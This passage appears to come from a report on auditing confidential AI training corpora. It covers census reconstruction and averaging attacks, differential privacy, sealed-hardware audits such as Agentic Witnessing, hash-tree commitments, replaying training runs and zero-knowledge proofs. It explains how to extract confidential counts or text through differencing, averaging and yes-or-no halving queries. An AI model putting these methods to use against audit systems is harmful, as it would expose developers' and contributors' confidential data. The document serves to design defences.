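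Ruggles and Van Riper also argued that the census asks for little sensitive information, and that an intruder couldn't tell which reconstructed records were right. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, similarly objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would give people different identities. According to *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, guessing that people belong to the majority race on their block is just the kind of inference that census data is meant to support.

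Abowd and colleagues answered Muralidhar by calculating how much the possible reconstructions could differ. This is how they found the 97 million people whose records have only one possible reconstruction. Nationwide, any other reconstruction could change at most 20.1% of the records.

They accept that, on average, guessing the majority race does about as well as their attack. With the marketing data it was right slightly more often, 46% of the time against 41%. But they argue the average is the wrong measure. In a county where 97% of people are White, anyone can guess a resident's race, even if that resident never filled in the form. The census breaks confidentiality only if an inference depends on the person's own answers.

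They therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, who were the only person of their sex and age group on the block, and whose block had only one solution. There were about 3.4 million of them. With excellent outside information, the attack linked 2.4 million of them, and about 95% of those links were correct. Guessing the majority race was correct 2.5% of the time.

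The bureau has the stronger argument, although its national match rates prove much less than they seem to. Ruggles and Van Riper concede that guesswork does badly in blocks with fewer than ten people, where their random method matched age and sex in only 2.6% of cases. The bureau's attack matched just over 20% in those blocks, even though it also had to get race and ethnicity right. Ruggles and Van Riper also agree that anyone can rearrange one of the published tables into nearly perfect records with ages in five-year groups. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much harm this could do. Learning a neighbour's race is seldom worth such an effort, but Abowd and colleagues point out that other census tables could reveal that a child is adopted or that a couple is in a same-sex marriage.

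### Averaging away the noise in TableBuilder

TableBuilder is an online tool that lets people count Australian census responses in categories of their choice. It had three defences. It changed each count by a small random amount and hid very small counts. It also made the same random change whenever two questions covered exactly the same people, so nobody could average out the changes by repeating a question.

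Asghar and Kaafar (2019) got around the third defence in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* by asking different sets of questions whose answers add up to the same total. Suppose someone wants the true number of men in a suburb. They ask for the number under 40 and the number aged 40 or over, then add the two answers. The sum is the true total plus two random errors. Splitting the men into two other sets of ages gives the same true total plus two new errors. There are 2,047 ways to split twelve age groups into two sets.

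If each error is a whole number from −2 to 2, the average over 200 splits has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so rounding it to the nearest whole number almost always gives the true count. To find a hidden count, such as one man in his thirties, the attacker works out the totals with and without that age group, then subtracts one from the other.

Asghar and Kaafar tested the method on invented data protected by a copy of the algorithm, partly because attacking real census records would have been unethical. The copy added noise of up to 2 and hid counts of four or fewer. With 200 splits for each category, or 400 queries, they recovered all 107 counts exactly, including the six that the copy had hidden. With 50 splits, they recovered 104.

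The Australian Bureau of Statistics rejected the academics' claims as "incorrect and alarmist" in its *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019). The agency also said it had addressed the weakness, according to iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified*. In a later letter to a journalist, *ABS response to TableBuilder article* (2019), the agency stressed that TableBuilder was for registered users and had no interface for other programs. Those limits would slow an attacker down, but Asghar and Kaafar note that a script could send the queries through the website, and that a guest version with fewer variables required no registration.

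A corpus gives an attacker many more ways to split a total. An auditor could divide the same documents by length, by first letter or by whether they contain the word "Tuesday", and get a new pair of errors each time.

### Differential privacy

Asghar and Kaafar conclude that the soundest defence is to add more noise as the number of queries grows. Differential privacy provides a way to calculate how much. It is a mathematical limit, set by a number called epsilon (ε), on how much one record can change the published results. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the procedure that produces the results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

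Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.11, so adding or removing a record can make any result at most 11% more likely. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, which gives very little protection.

The usual way to meet the limit for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

(1 ÷ 2b) × e^(−|x| ÷ b), where b = Δ ÷ ε.

Here x is the noise and Δ is the most that one record can change the answer. For a count of documents, Δ is 1. The noise exceeds 3b in either direction about 5% of the time.

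If a data holder answers several queries about the same data with ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the total ε is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + …. The data holder can therefore set a total budget and stop answering once the auditor has used it up.

Suppose the budget is 1 and the auditor wants ten counts. Each gets an ε of 0.1, so b is 10, and each reported count will be within 30 of the true count about 95% of the time. An error of 30 hardly matters in a count of 60 million news articles.

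The budget also prevents an auditor from averaging away the noise. To answer 400 queries within the same total, the data holder must use an ε of 0.0025 for each, which makes b equal to 400. If all 400 queries have the same true answer, the average of the noisy answers would still typically be off by about 28.

### A source with a million documents

The guarantee above protects one document. For a group of k documents, the limit becomes e^(kε), so the protection weakens quickly as the group grows. For the publisher with a million articles and a total ε of 1, the limit is e^(1,000,000), which is too large to provide any meaningful protection.

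In the opening example, if the data holder adds noise with a b of 10 to both news counts, subtracting one from the other still gives the publisher's contribution to within about 41 articles, 95% of the time. An error of 41 in a million is too small to protect a publisher or developer who wants to keep the figure secret. Copies cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because a leaked letter that appears on 500 websites counts as 500 records.

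The data holder could protect whole sources instead. If no source has more than a million documents, Δ is a million. For a single count with an ε of 1, b is also a million, and the reported number of news articles will usually be between 57 and 63 million. This protects the publisher, because nobody could be confident from this count that its articles were in the corpus.

A rival still learns that news makes up between about 14% and 16% of the corpus. Differential privacy is meant to preserve totals like this and hide only what any one contributor added. Adding enough noise to hide the share of news from rivals would also hide it from the auditor, so any setting that leaves the answer useful also exposes the composition of the corpus.

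### The cost for rare content

Noise distorts small counts the most, and those are often the counts auditors want. Suppose again that the corpus contains four documents about making a virus more transmissible. With a b of 10, the reported count could easily be anything from −26 to 34. Even if the auditor asked only for a yes or no, and the software answered yes when the noisy count was above two, the answer would be wrong 41% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

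The definition implies that with an ε of 0.1, four documents can make any result at most e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as likely as it would be with none. Using a whole budget of 1 on this question would reduce the error rate to about 7% but leave nothing for other questions.

The Census Bureau faced the same trade-off when it used differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. Its accuracy on the most exposed group fell from 95% to about 22%, roughly what an attacker would get by guessing race in proportion to the block's racial makeup. The bureau's older method of swapping households between areas protected people much less. Even with half of all households swapped, the attack was right 78% of the time.

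But in blocks with fewer than ten people, the share of rebuilt records that matched the original census fell from 74% to 8%. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a house that the bureau reported as having 14 residents when it had five or fewer. In *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, Ruggles (2024) calls the programme a failure and complains that it deliberately added error to every population figure for areas smaller than a state.

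Noise makes sense in an audit only where a single record needs protecting, such as in a count of people whose medical details appear in the corpus. The four virus documents need protection from readers who would misuse them, but an exact count helps those readers very little.

### Caps, logs, ranges and yes-or-no answers

The other defences have different gaps. The table applies each of them to the examples above.

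| Defence | One publisher's share, from two counts | News as a share of the corpus | Four documents about a virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on queries | Exposed, since two are enough | Exposed | Counted exactly |
| Log of all past releases | Protected if both counts are in the log | Exposed | Counted exactly |
| Coarse ranges | Usually hidden if the ranges are wide | Known roughly | Lost unless the lowest ranges are narrow |
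| Yes-or-no answers | Hidden unless a question targets it | Narrowed with each question | Reported as present |
| Noise set to protect one document | Exposed | Exposed | Lost if epsilon is small |

A cap works well against attacks that need many answers. The TableBuilder method used 400 queries for each count, and the census attack drew on billions of published figures. An audit report with 20 figures gives an attacker far less data, so full reconstruction is a smaller danger for a corpus than simple subtraction. But a low cap also restricts honest auditors, who often need several attempts to get a search right. A fairer rule would cap the results that leave the facility and let auditors run as many searches as they like inside it.

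A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but an auditor can combine several answers to work out a confidential figure. For example, an auditor could ask whether code makes up more than 50% of the corpus, then more than 25% or 75%, depending on the first answer. By continuing to halve the range, the auditor can find the share to within one percentage point in seven questions.

The same approach can extract text. Suppose the auditor knows the first few words of a confidential letter and may ask whether any document contains a given phrase. The auditor can find the next word from a vocabulary of 65,000 in about 16 questions by testing half of the possible words at a time. A 20-word sentence would take about 320 questions, or fewer if a language model suggested the most likely words first. A limit on the total number of bits would prevent this. Agentic Witnessing, a proposed system for audits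 by software inside sealed hardware, sets a limit of 80 bits, which is enough for five words at 16 bits each.

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding noise to statistics in new publications by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. They must prefer "coarsening", which means rounding, grouping or using ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, and that less data may be published for small areas and population groups. Reports by outside researchers at the federal research data centres are exempt if they carry a disclaimer.

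The government argues that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trusted. Critics including Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the order moves protection back towards the standards of the 1980 census. The change has also disrupted publication. The bureau has indefinitely delayed its one-year results from the 2025 American Community Survey, according to Quinterno (2026) in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*.

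Most of the ages in the block tables were already grouped before the 2010 attack, so coarse categories alone are not reliable protection. Ranges protect an audit better because an audit publishes so few figures. If the only answers allowed were "under 50 million", "50 to 75 million" and "over 75 million", both news counts would fall in the middle range and subtraction would reveal nothing. But an auditor who could choose the categories might add other documents to the count until it was just above 50 million, then remove the publisher and see whether the range changed. The two sides should therefore fix the categories and ranges before the audit.

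A log of past releases is the most direct defense against differencing. Before releasing a count, software would compare the documents it includes with those in every earlier count, and warn the checker if the difference came mostly from one source. Storing one bit for each of 400 million documents takes a manageable 50 megabytes per query. The log has to cover every auditor who has worked on the corpus, since two of them could pool their results.

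Comparing results in pairs would catch the copyright-line example, but a leak can also come from combining three or more results. A hundred results form 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ combinations of any size, so no checker could examine them all. Asghar and Kaafar warn that when users can ask questions freely, it may be impossible to write a program that audits all their questions. The log also can't include what a reader knows from elsewhere, such as a licensing deal that a publisher has announced.

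Even a refusal can leak information. If the checker releases the first news count and refuses the second, the auditor may guess that the copyright line belongs to a large supplier. The risk is lower if the auditor submits all the questions at the start. An independent checker can then run them all, look for differences between the results, and redraw the categories before the auditor sees any answers.

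## Software auditors inside sealed hardware

An independent checker who runs an auditor's questions on a developer's data has to see both, so both sides must trust the same person. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could run the questions without anyone seeing both. It is a sealed area of a processor, built so that the machine's operator cannot read or change what is inside. The auditor sends in the questions, the developer sends in the data, and a program that both sides have read processes them and releases only the kind of answer they agreed on.

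### How each side checks the program

Neither side can look inside a running TEE, so they need proof that it contains the program they agreed on. Remote attestation provides this proof in the form of a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program. In an audit, the steps would be:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a program, read its source code and calculate its fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program.
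2. The operator starts the program in the TEE. The processor calculates the fingerprint of what it has actually loaded, which engineers call the measurement.
3. The program creates two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the TEE.
4. Each side sends a random number. The processor signs the measurement, the public key and the random number with a secret key held in the hardware.
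5. Each side checks the signed statement.
6. The auditor encrypts its questions with the public key, and the developer does the same with its data. The program decrypts both inside the TEE.
7. The program releases the answer and shuts down, leaving nothing behind.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed statement in its simplest form as

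signature = Sign(Hash(code), nonce),

where Hash(code) is the measurement and the nonce is the random number. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the three checks in step 5. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match the agreed program, and the random number must be the one just sent, since otherwise someone could be replaying an old statement.

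If the statement passes, both sides know that a genuine chip is running the program they read. The developer knows that the program's limits on answers apply, and the auditor knows that the developer cannot read the questions. The auditor still needs separate proof that the developer loaded the real training corpus.

In remote execution, the developer can't check the auditor's code for leaks if that code is hidden. A TEE also eases this problem, because the program can be public while only the questions stay secret. If the program has to be secret too, attestation helps less, because a fingerprint does not reveal what a program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a workaround in which a language model inside a TEE reads the secret code and scores it for known vulnerabilities and backdoors.

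Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get secrets out of TEEs, and the UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, lists stronger protection against such leaks among the advances AI systems still need.

### Trials with developers and government institutes

The trials with AI developers have all tested models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that OpenMined's 2024 trial on GPT-2 used five rows of data and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) with a TEE. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and computing the result took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

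Google DeepMind's test in August 2026 was more realistic because the model and the prompts were actually secret. According to OpenMined, AVERI's prompts came from the benchmarking group MLCommons. The test ran on a cloud owned by Google DeepMind's parent company, so the operator was not neutral and the evaluators depended heavily on the attestation.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that keep the data, the model or the test questions confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement*. The agreement covers planned research and reports no results. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells sealed computing, says that evaluation code written without TEEs in mind worked well enough on its system in a project with the think tank Pour Demain.

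### Attestable Audits and the cost of sealing

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a secret model on secret questions. The developer encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the questions and scoring code, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) runs the test. The TEE publishes one overall score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code. Customers can later check that the model they are using is the one that was tested.

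The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They had to compress the model to fit. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam was 51.4%, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. The running costs were as follows (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
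|---|---|---|
| TEE on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor with the same number of cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

The prices Schnabl and colleagues give imply that their system, with the TEE, costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The ratio they report, 21.7, is for an ordinary processor without a TEE.

Most of the slowdown comes from running without a GPU, and newer hardware avoids this. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which a trusted execution environment added less than 7% to running time. The slowdown is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from using one.

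Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce, but it weakens confidentiality, because a single faulty TEE can leak the secrets.

Their system tests a model, but a TEE can also run a fixed program on a corpus. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) did this with BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, on an H100 machine with real TEEs. The program calculated statistics about the text, and the hardware signed the result together with a fingerprint of the data. When the corpus fitted into the TEE's memory, the fingerprint and signature added about four seconds to a job of more than five and a half hours. When the program read the corpus from disk, it had to fingerprint each record as it arrived, which lengthened the job from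 332 minutes to 577. A commercial corpus would need this slower method.

### Agentic Witnessing

A fixed program can count words, but it cannot reliably tell whether a document explains how to make a virus more transmissible. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving such questions to a language model that both sides trust. In one of its examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The regulator and the company agree on a model and a prompt, the model reads the company's code, and the system can output only "YES" or "NO".

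Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a working prototype of a similar idea, built at ARIA, a British government research agency. It has three parties, each represented by software:

- The *verifier* acts for the outside auditor. It breaks a broad question into a series of narrow ones and chooses each in light of the previous answers.
- The *prover* runs on the machines of the company under audit. It holds the files and supplies them on request.
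- The *auditor* is a program inside the TEE, called the software auditor below to distinguish it from the human one. It uses a language model to decide which files to read and how to answer.

Before the session, the company takes a fingerprint of every file, lists the fingerprints, and takes a fingerprint of the list. The software auditor checks each file it receives against the list and stops if they differ, so the company can't edit a file after seeing what the auditor is looking for. The company also issues a signed ticket that limits the number of questions (for example, to 40) and the number of searches and file requests per question (for example, to 50).

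The software auditor can answer only true, false, unsure or error. A simple filter blocks everything else, so the language model cannot pass on a quotation even if someone persuades it to try.

Both the company and the software auditor keep a log of every request and reply. The log is a chain of fingerprints:

H₀ = Hash(fingerprint of the file list, ticket)

Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁, request i, reply i)

Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier ones, so changing or removing an entry would change every fingerprint after it. Both parties sign the chain as it grows. If the company later denies supplying a file, the log can show whether it did.

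The human auditor receives the answers without the reasons for them. The software auditor includes its reasons in a full record of the session, which it encrypts so that only the company can open it. Rowstron did this so that the company could defend itself in court.

This design protects the company's data much better than it protects the auditor's questions. The files stay on the company's machines, so the company sees every search and file request during the audit, and afterwards it can read the questions in the full record. To keep the questions secret, an auditor would need the corpus loaded into the TEE, and the pattern of reads would have to reveal nothing about them. Duddu and He do this by having the model read the whole collection in the same order for every set of questions. Their collection had 1,000 passages, and reading 400 million documents this way would take far more computation.

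### What 80 bits can reveal

With four possible answers, one question can have four outcomes and two questions can have 16. Forty questions can have 4⁴⁰ outcomes, which equals 2⁸⁰. The most anyone can learn from the answers is which of these outcomes occurred, so the leak is at most

40 × log₂(4) = 40 × 2 = 80 bits.

The bound holds no matter how the auditor chooses the questions. It covers only the content of the answers, so the time taken to produce them could still reveal a little more. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, but the prototype does not do this.

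In practice most answers would be true or false, so a session would reveal closer to 40 bits. That is too little to copy a document but enough to learn about the composition of a corpus. An auditor could find out whether each of 40 named publishers had supplied text, or use the halving method, at seven questions per figure, to find the shares of five kinds of text.

The information that auditors can extract also adds up across sessions. The limit makes it infeasible to extract a 256-bit encryption key in one session, as Rowstron argues, but four sessions allow up to 320 bits. The limit should therefore apply to the total across all sessions and auditors, as a privacy budget does. An independent body could also approve the questions in advance and refuse any that serve only to identify suppliers. Rowstron suggests letting the company approve them, but then the company would know the questions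 before the audit began.

### The test on 21 code repositories

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The verifier had five broad questions about each:

1. Does the code implement what the paper describes?
2. Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
3. Is the code complete, and has someone tested it?
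4. Is it of production or prototype quality?
5. Are its cryptographic functions correct?

The first two should normally get a yes, and 37 of the 42 answers were yes. The other five seemed correct when Rowstron checked them. One repository, for example, mentioned the paper's system but lacked its main components.

As a control, Rowstron ran the test again with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each repository. All 42 answers to the first two questions were correctly no. This is good evidence that the system was not approving everything, although a random paper is easy to rule out. The system faced a harder case when it audited its own code. An early draft of Rowstron's paper described a limit on questions, but nobody had programmed that limit yet, and the system detected that it was missing.

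The other three questions do not depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same. Of these 63 answers, 18 (29%) changed. Rowstron reports under 20%, which is correct only if the total includes the first two questions, whose answers were supposed to change.

Rowstron also put the same questions to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files. It disagreed with 11 of the software auditor's answers, all to the last three questions. In one case, the auditor had called a repository complete, but Gemini CLI reported that its source files were empty skeletons. The agreement on the other answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because both systems used Google's Gemini models and Rowstron did not check every finding by hand.

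An audit with the correct paper took between 20 and 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model. The verifier asked between 23 and 54 questions per repository. Seven audits used more than 40, so they would have run out if the standard limit had covered the whole audit. The company under audit sets that limit and could set it too low for the auditor to finish.

### From code to a training corpus

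Rowstron expects the approach to work on documents and other data but tested it only on code, in repositories of up to about 25 megabytes. The software auditor can make 2,000 requests in a session, 50 for each of 40 questions. Even if it opened a new document with every request, it would read one in every 200,000 documents in a corpus of 400 million.

The software auditor would therefore depend almost entirely on search, and in this design the company runs the search tool. A dishonest company could leave documents out of the results. Rowstron points out that the software auditor would notice if it later opened a file that an earlier search should have returned. That is a reasonable safeguard for a few hundred files, but the software auditor would hardly ever open the right file by chance among 400 million. Running a search program inside the TEE on the fingerprinted corpus would be much safer.

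The prototype simulated the TEE's attestation because Rowstron's computer lacked the hardware for a real one. The software auditor also sent the text it read to an outside model, Gemini 3 Pro, because smaller models that fit inside a TEE gave worse results. A company that already trusts Google with its code may accept this, but an AI developer would be sending training data to a direct competitor. Using the developer's own model would keep the data in-house, but the developer would then control the model auditing it.

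Other projects have solved parts of the problem:

| System | What it examined | What did the examining | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | A language model | A fixed test | Real |
| PAL\*M | A text corpus | A fixed program | Real |
| Agentic Witnessing | Code repositories | A language model outside the TEE | Simulated |
| Trusted Model Environment | Small text collections | A language model inside the TEE | Real |

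None of them combined a language model inside a real TEE with a full training corpus. Duddu and He came closest to running the language model in a real TEE, using open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found that a model in a TEE can still reveal private text in its replies, so they added special training and a second model to check each output. Restricting the answers to four words is a simpler protection for questions that can be answered that way.

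### A yes or no as evidence

A regulator who receives a "true" from a system like this knows that a published program produced it from a fixed set of files and that nobody altered the result afterwards. That is much better than the developer's own assurance, and no outsider has had to read the data. The software can also apply the same test to every company. Regulators already act on readings from instruments that give no explanation, such as breathalysers, once someone has measured their error rate.

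Nobody appears to have published that measurement for a software auditor on a training corpus. Language models make mistakes, and the material they read can mislead them. Bicakci, who proposes a TEE for scoring grant applications, stresses that attestation shows which model processed which input, but not whether the model judged it well. In that design, a human panel makes the final decision. A regulator using Agentic Witnessing would have even less information, since it could not see the passage behind an answer, and the company under investigation would hold the only key to the reasons.

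A numerical example helps reconcile the two views. Suppose that one corpus in ten breaks a rule, and that a software auditor detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 corpora, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 45. A "true" result would then be right two times in three, which is a good reason to order an inspection but a poor basis for a fine. A "false" result would be wrong only about 1% of the time, but that assumes the 90% detection rate, which could be far lower if the auditor's search is weak.

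An auditor could measure both error rates by mixing labelled documents into a copy of the corpus, as in EleutherAI's trial. The program could also run each question through several models and release only the majority answer, which would reveal no more bits than a single model's answer.

An ordinary program is better evidence than a model's answer when the question is precise. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much weaker model than today's, to check solutions to a mathematical puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time. It did better at writing code to check them, and a regulator could read and rerun that code.

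If the answer to a question that needs judgement is disputed, someone other than the developer should be able to open the sealed record. An independent body could hold a second key, and a human expert could then read the few documents behind the answer inside a secure research facility.

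## Checking that the corpus shown is the corpus used

In September 2021 Facebook told a group of academics that a dataset it had given them was missing about half of its American users. Facebook had left out everyone in the US with no detectable political leaning. The academics belonged to Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018 to give researchers access to Facebook's data. The dataset covered how people viewed, clicked and shared web links, and researchers had been using it for about two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

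Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published on its most popular posts. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that researchers said they had lost months of work and that some doctorates were at risk. Facebook blamed a "technical error", according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*.

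Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis on the corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. The share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. They still reached their main finding, that the dataset exaggerated the share of fake news by covering only links with at least 100 public shares, but the exaggeration was about threefold instead of fourfold. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which fits the company's claim that it was an accident.

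Giglietto could find the error because he could see the data and compare it with public figures. An auditor of a training corpus may be unable to do either, and safeguards against leaks make missing data harder to notice. An auditor who runs code remotely never sees the documents. Reporting totals as ranges or with added noise can hide discrepancies. A software auditor gives the same answer, "false", whether the corpus is clean or the developer left out a folder.

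### Fixing the corpus with a hash tree

A developer can make it impossible to change a corpus unnoticed by giving the auditor a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset. The usual method is a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree:

1. The developer adds a random number to each document and computes a 32-byte fingerprint of the result.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair, which leaves half as many.
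3. It repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, remains. The auditor keeps the root.

To prove later that a document belongs to the corpus, the developer supplies the document, its random number, and the fingerprint it was paired with at each level. The auditor recomputes the path upwards and checks that it ends at the root. For a corpus of about 17 billion documents (2³⁴), the tree has 34 levels, so the proof contains 34 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 1,088 bytes in total. The developer has to store about 1.1 terabytes of fingerprints, which is small compared with the corpus.

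The random numbers protect the other documents. Without them, someone who received a proof could compute the fingerprint of a well-known news article and see whether it matched one in the proof.

The developer must hand over the root before it learns what the auditor is looking for, ideally when training starts. It should also register only one root for each model, because a developer with several could show the auditor whichever corpus looked best.

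### What a random sample can catch

A root does not show that the developer ran the auditor's search on the committed corpus. In EleutherAI's trial, for example, the evaluator had no proof of which data the code had run on. Making the program include the root in its results would not help if the developer runs it, because the developer already knows the root and could copy it in.

The auditor can instead choose positions in the tree at random and ask for those documents with their proofs. Someone inside a secure facility then checks whether the search treated each one correctly. If the developer skipped a fraction f of the corpus, the chance that a sample of n documents includes at least one skipped document is

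1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The same formula gives the chance of finding any kind of content that makes up a fraction f of the corpus. For a 95% chance, (1 − f)ⁿ must equal 0.05, which makes n about 3 ÷ f. Finding content that makes up one document in a thousand therefore takes a sample of about 3,000 documents. For one in a million, it takes about 3 million, and a person who spent a minute on each would need more than 25 years of full-time work.

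Software can read a sample of that size, and sampling works well for catching a developer that hid a tenth of its data. It still fails for the rarest content, such as a single hidden folder. In the earlier example of four virus documents in a corpus of 400 million, the auditor would have to draw about 211 million documents, more than half the corpus, for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

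### Replaying the training run

A commitment shows that a dataset has not changed, but not that the developer trained the model on it. A developer could commit to a clean corpus and then train on that corpus plus a collection of pirated books.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed an early solution called proof of training data. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then runs three kinds of test.

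The first concerns the order of the data. A random seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the documents. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the documents themselves:

seed = Hash(Hash(d₁), Hash(d₂), …, r),

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the documents and r is a random number chosen by the developer. Changing one character of one document produces a completely different order. A developer that trained on one dataset therefore cannot find another that fits the same checkpoints.

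The auditor also tests what the model remembers. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

average loss of W on documents held out of training − loss of W on d,

where the loss is higher the worse the model predicts the text. If the developer's account is true, this should peak at the first checkpoint after the model saw d. Finally, the auditor retrains any suspicious stretch of the run and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

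Testing 1% of the documents takes about 1.3% of the computation used in training, plus any retraining. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and also tested public checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters.

The memory test works only on documents the developer has listed, so it cannot reveal extra ones. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, the test did not detect it, but the weights changed by a suspicious amount and retraining confirmed the addition. A modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection, and the researchers say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist before training starts.

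A small amount of undisclosed training data can go undetected because repeating a training run normally gives slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so the auditor has to accept a near match. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this difficulty by fixing the order of every operation. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps and get exactly the same result, even on a different kind of chip. If a step had used even one undisclosed document, replaying it with the disclosed data would give a different result.

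Training this way was about five times slower than normal. Replaying the whole run would take as much computation as training the model again, so Donaghy and colleagues suggest that many volunteers each check a few steps. This works because all the data is public. A confidential audit would have far fewer people, and an auditor who replayed 1,000 random steps would have only about a 1% chance of checking any particular step. Most steps of this run used 1,152 sequences of text, so one step could easily include all four virus documents.

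*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies exact replay to fine-tuning. The company doing the fine-tuning commits to its records with a hash tree before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. Separate experiments reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. If 5 of 200 steps are false, checking 10 at random finds at least one of them about 23% of the time.

The auditor can sometimes save time by concentrating on steps with unusual records instead of sampling at random. This cut the time needed by 49% and 67% in two tests where the cheating involved the learning rate, but it took 38% longer than random sampling when the company had skipped steps and the records looked normal. The prototype does not check that each batch of documents belongs to the committed dataset, so it is not yet a complete test of a corpus.

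### Zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor has to see some of the data to replay a training step. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets anyone check that a computation on committed data was correct without seeing the data.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments to its dataset and final weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. The auditor then sends a question as a program. The developer runs it on the committed data and returns the answer with a proof that the program was run correctly. The auditor learns the answer and the model's architecture. The developer sees the question only after committing to the corpus, so it can't remove anything in response.

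Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, while checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. A copyright audit, which compared each of 1,020 flower pictures with a rights holder's work, cost $108. At the same price per item, auditing 400 million documents would cost about $42 million. An audit of how different training would change the recommender's behavior cost $8,456, because it required proving two training runs.

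More recent systems handle much larger models but prove less about their training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves fine-tuning steps on models with up to 13 billion parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The proof therefore covers only the fine-tuning data, not the much larger corpus used to train the original model.

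*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one such step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If proofs of full training had the same overhead, the 28 days that Donaghy and colleagues needed for their small model would become about 76 years on the same machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes proofs of training as prototypes, and given these figures, they seem likely to remain so for large corpora unless proving becomes far faster.

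### Attested training

A developer could instead run the whole training job inside TEEs. The signed statement would link the fingerprints of the corpus, the training program and the finished weights. An outsider would see only the fingerprints and the program. Xia and colleagues describe TEEs as faster than zero-knowledge proofs.

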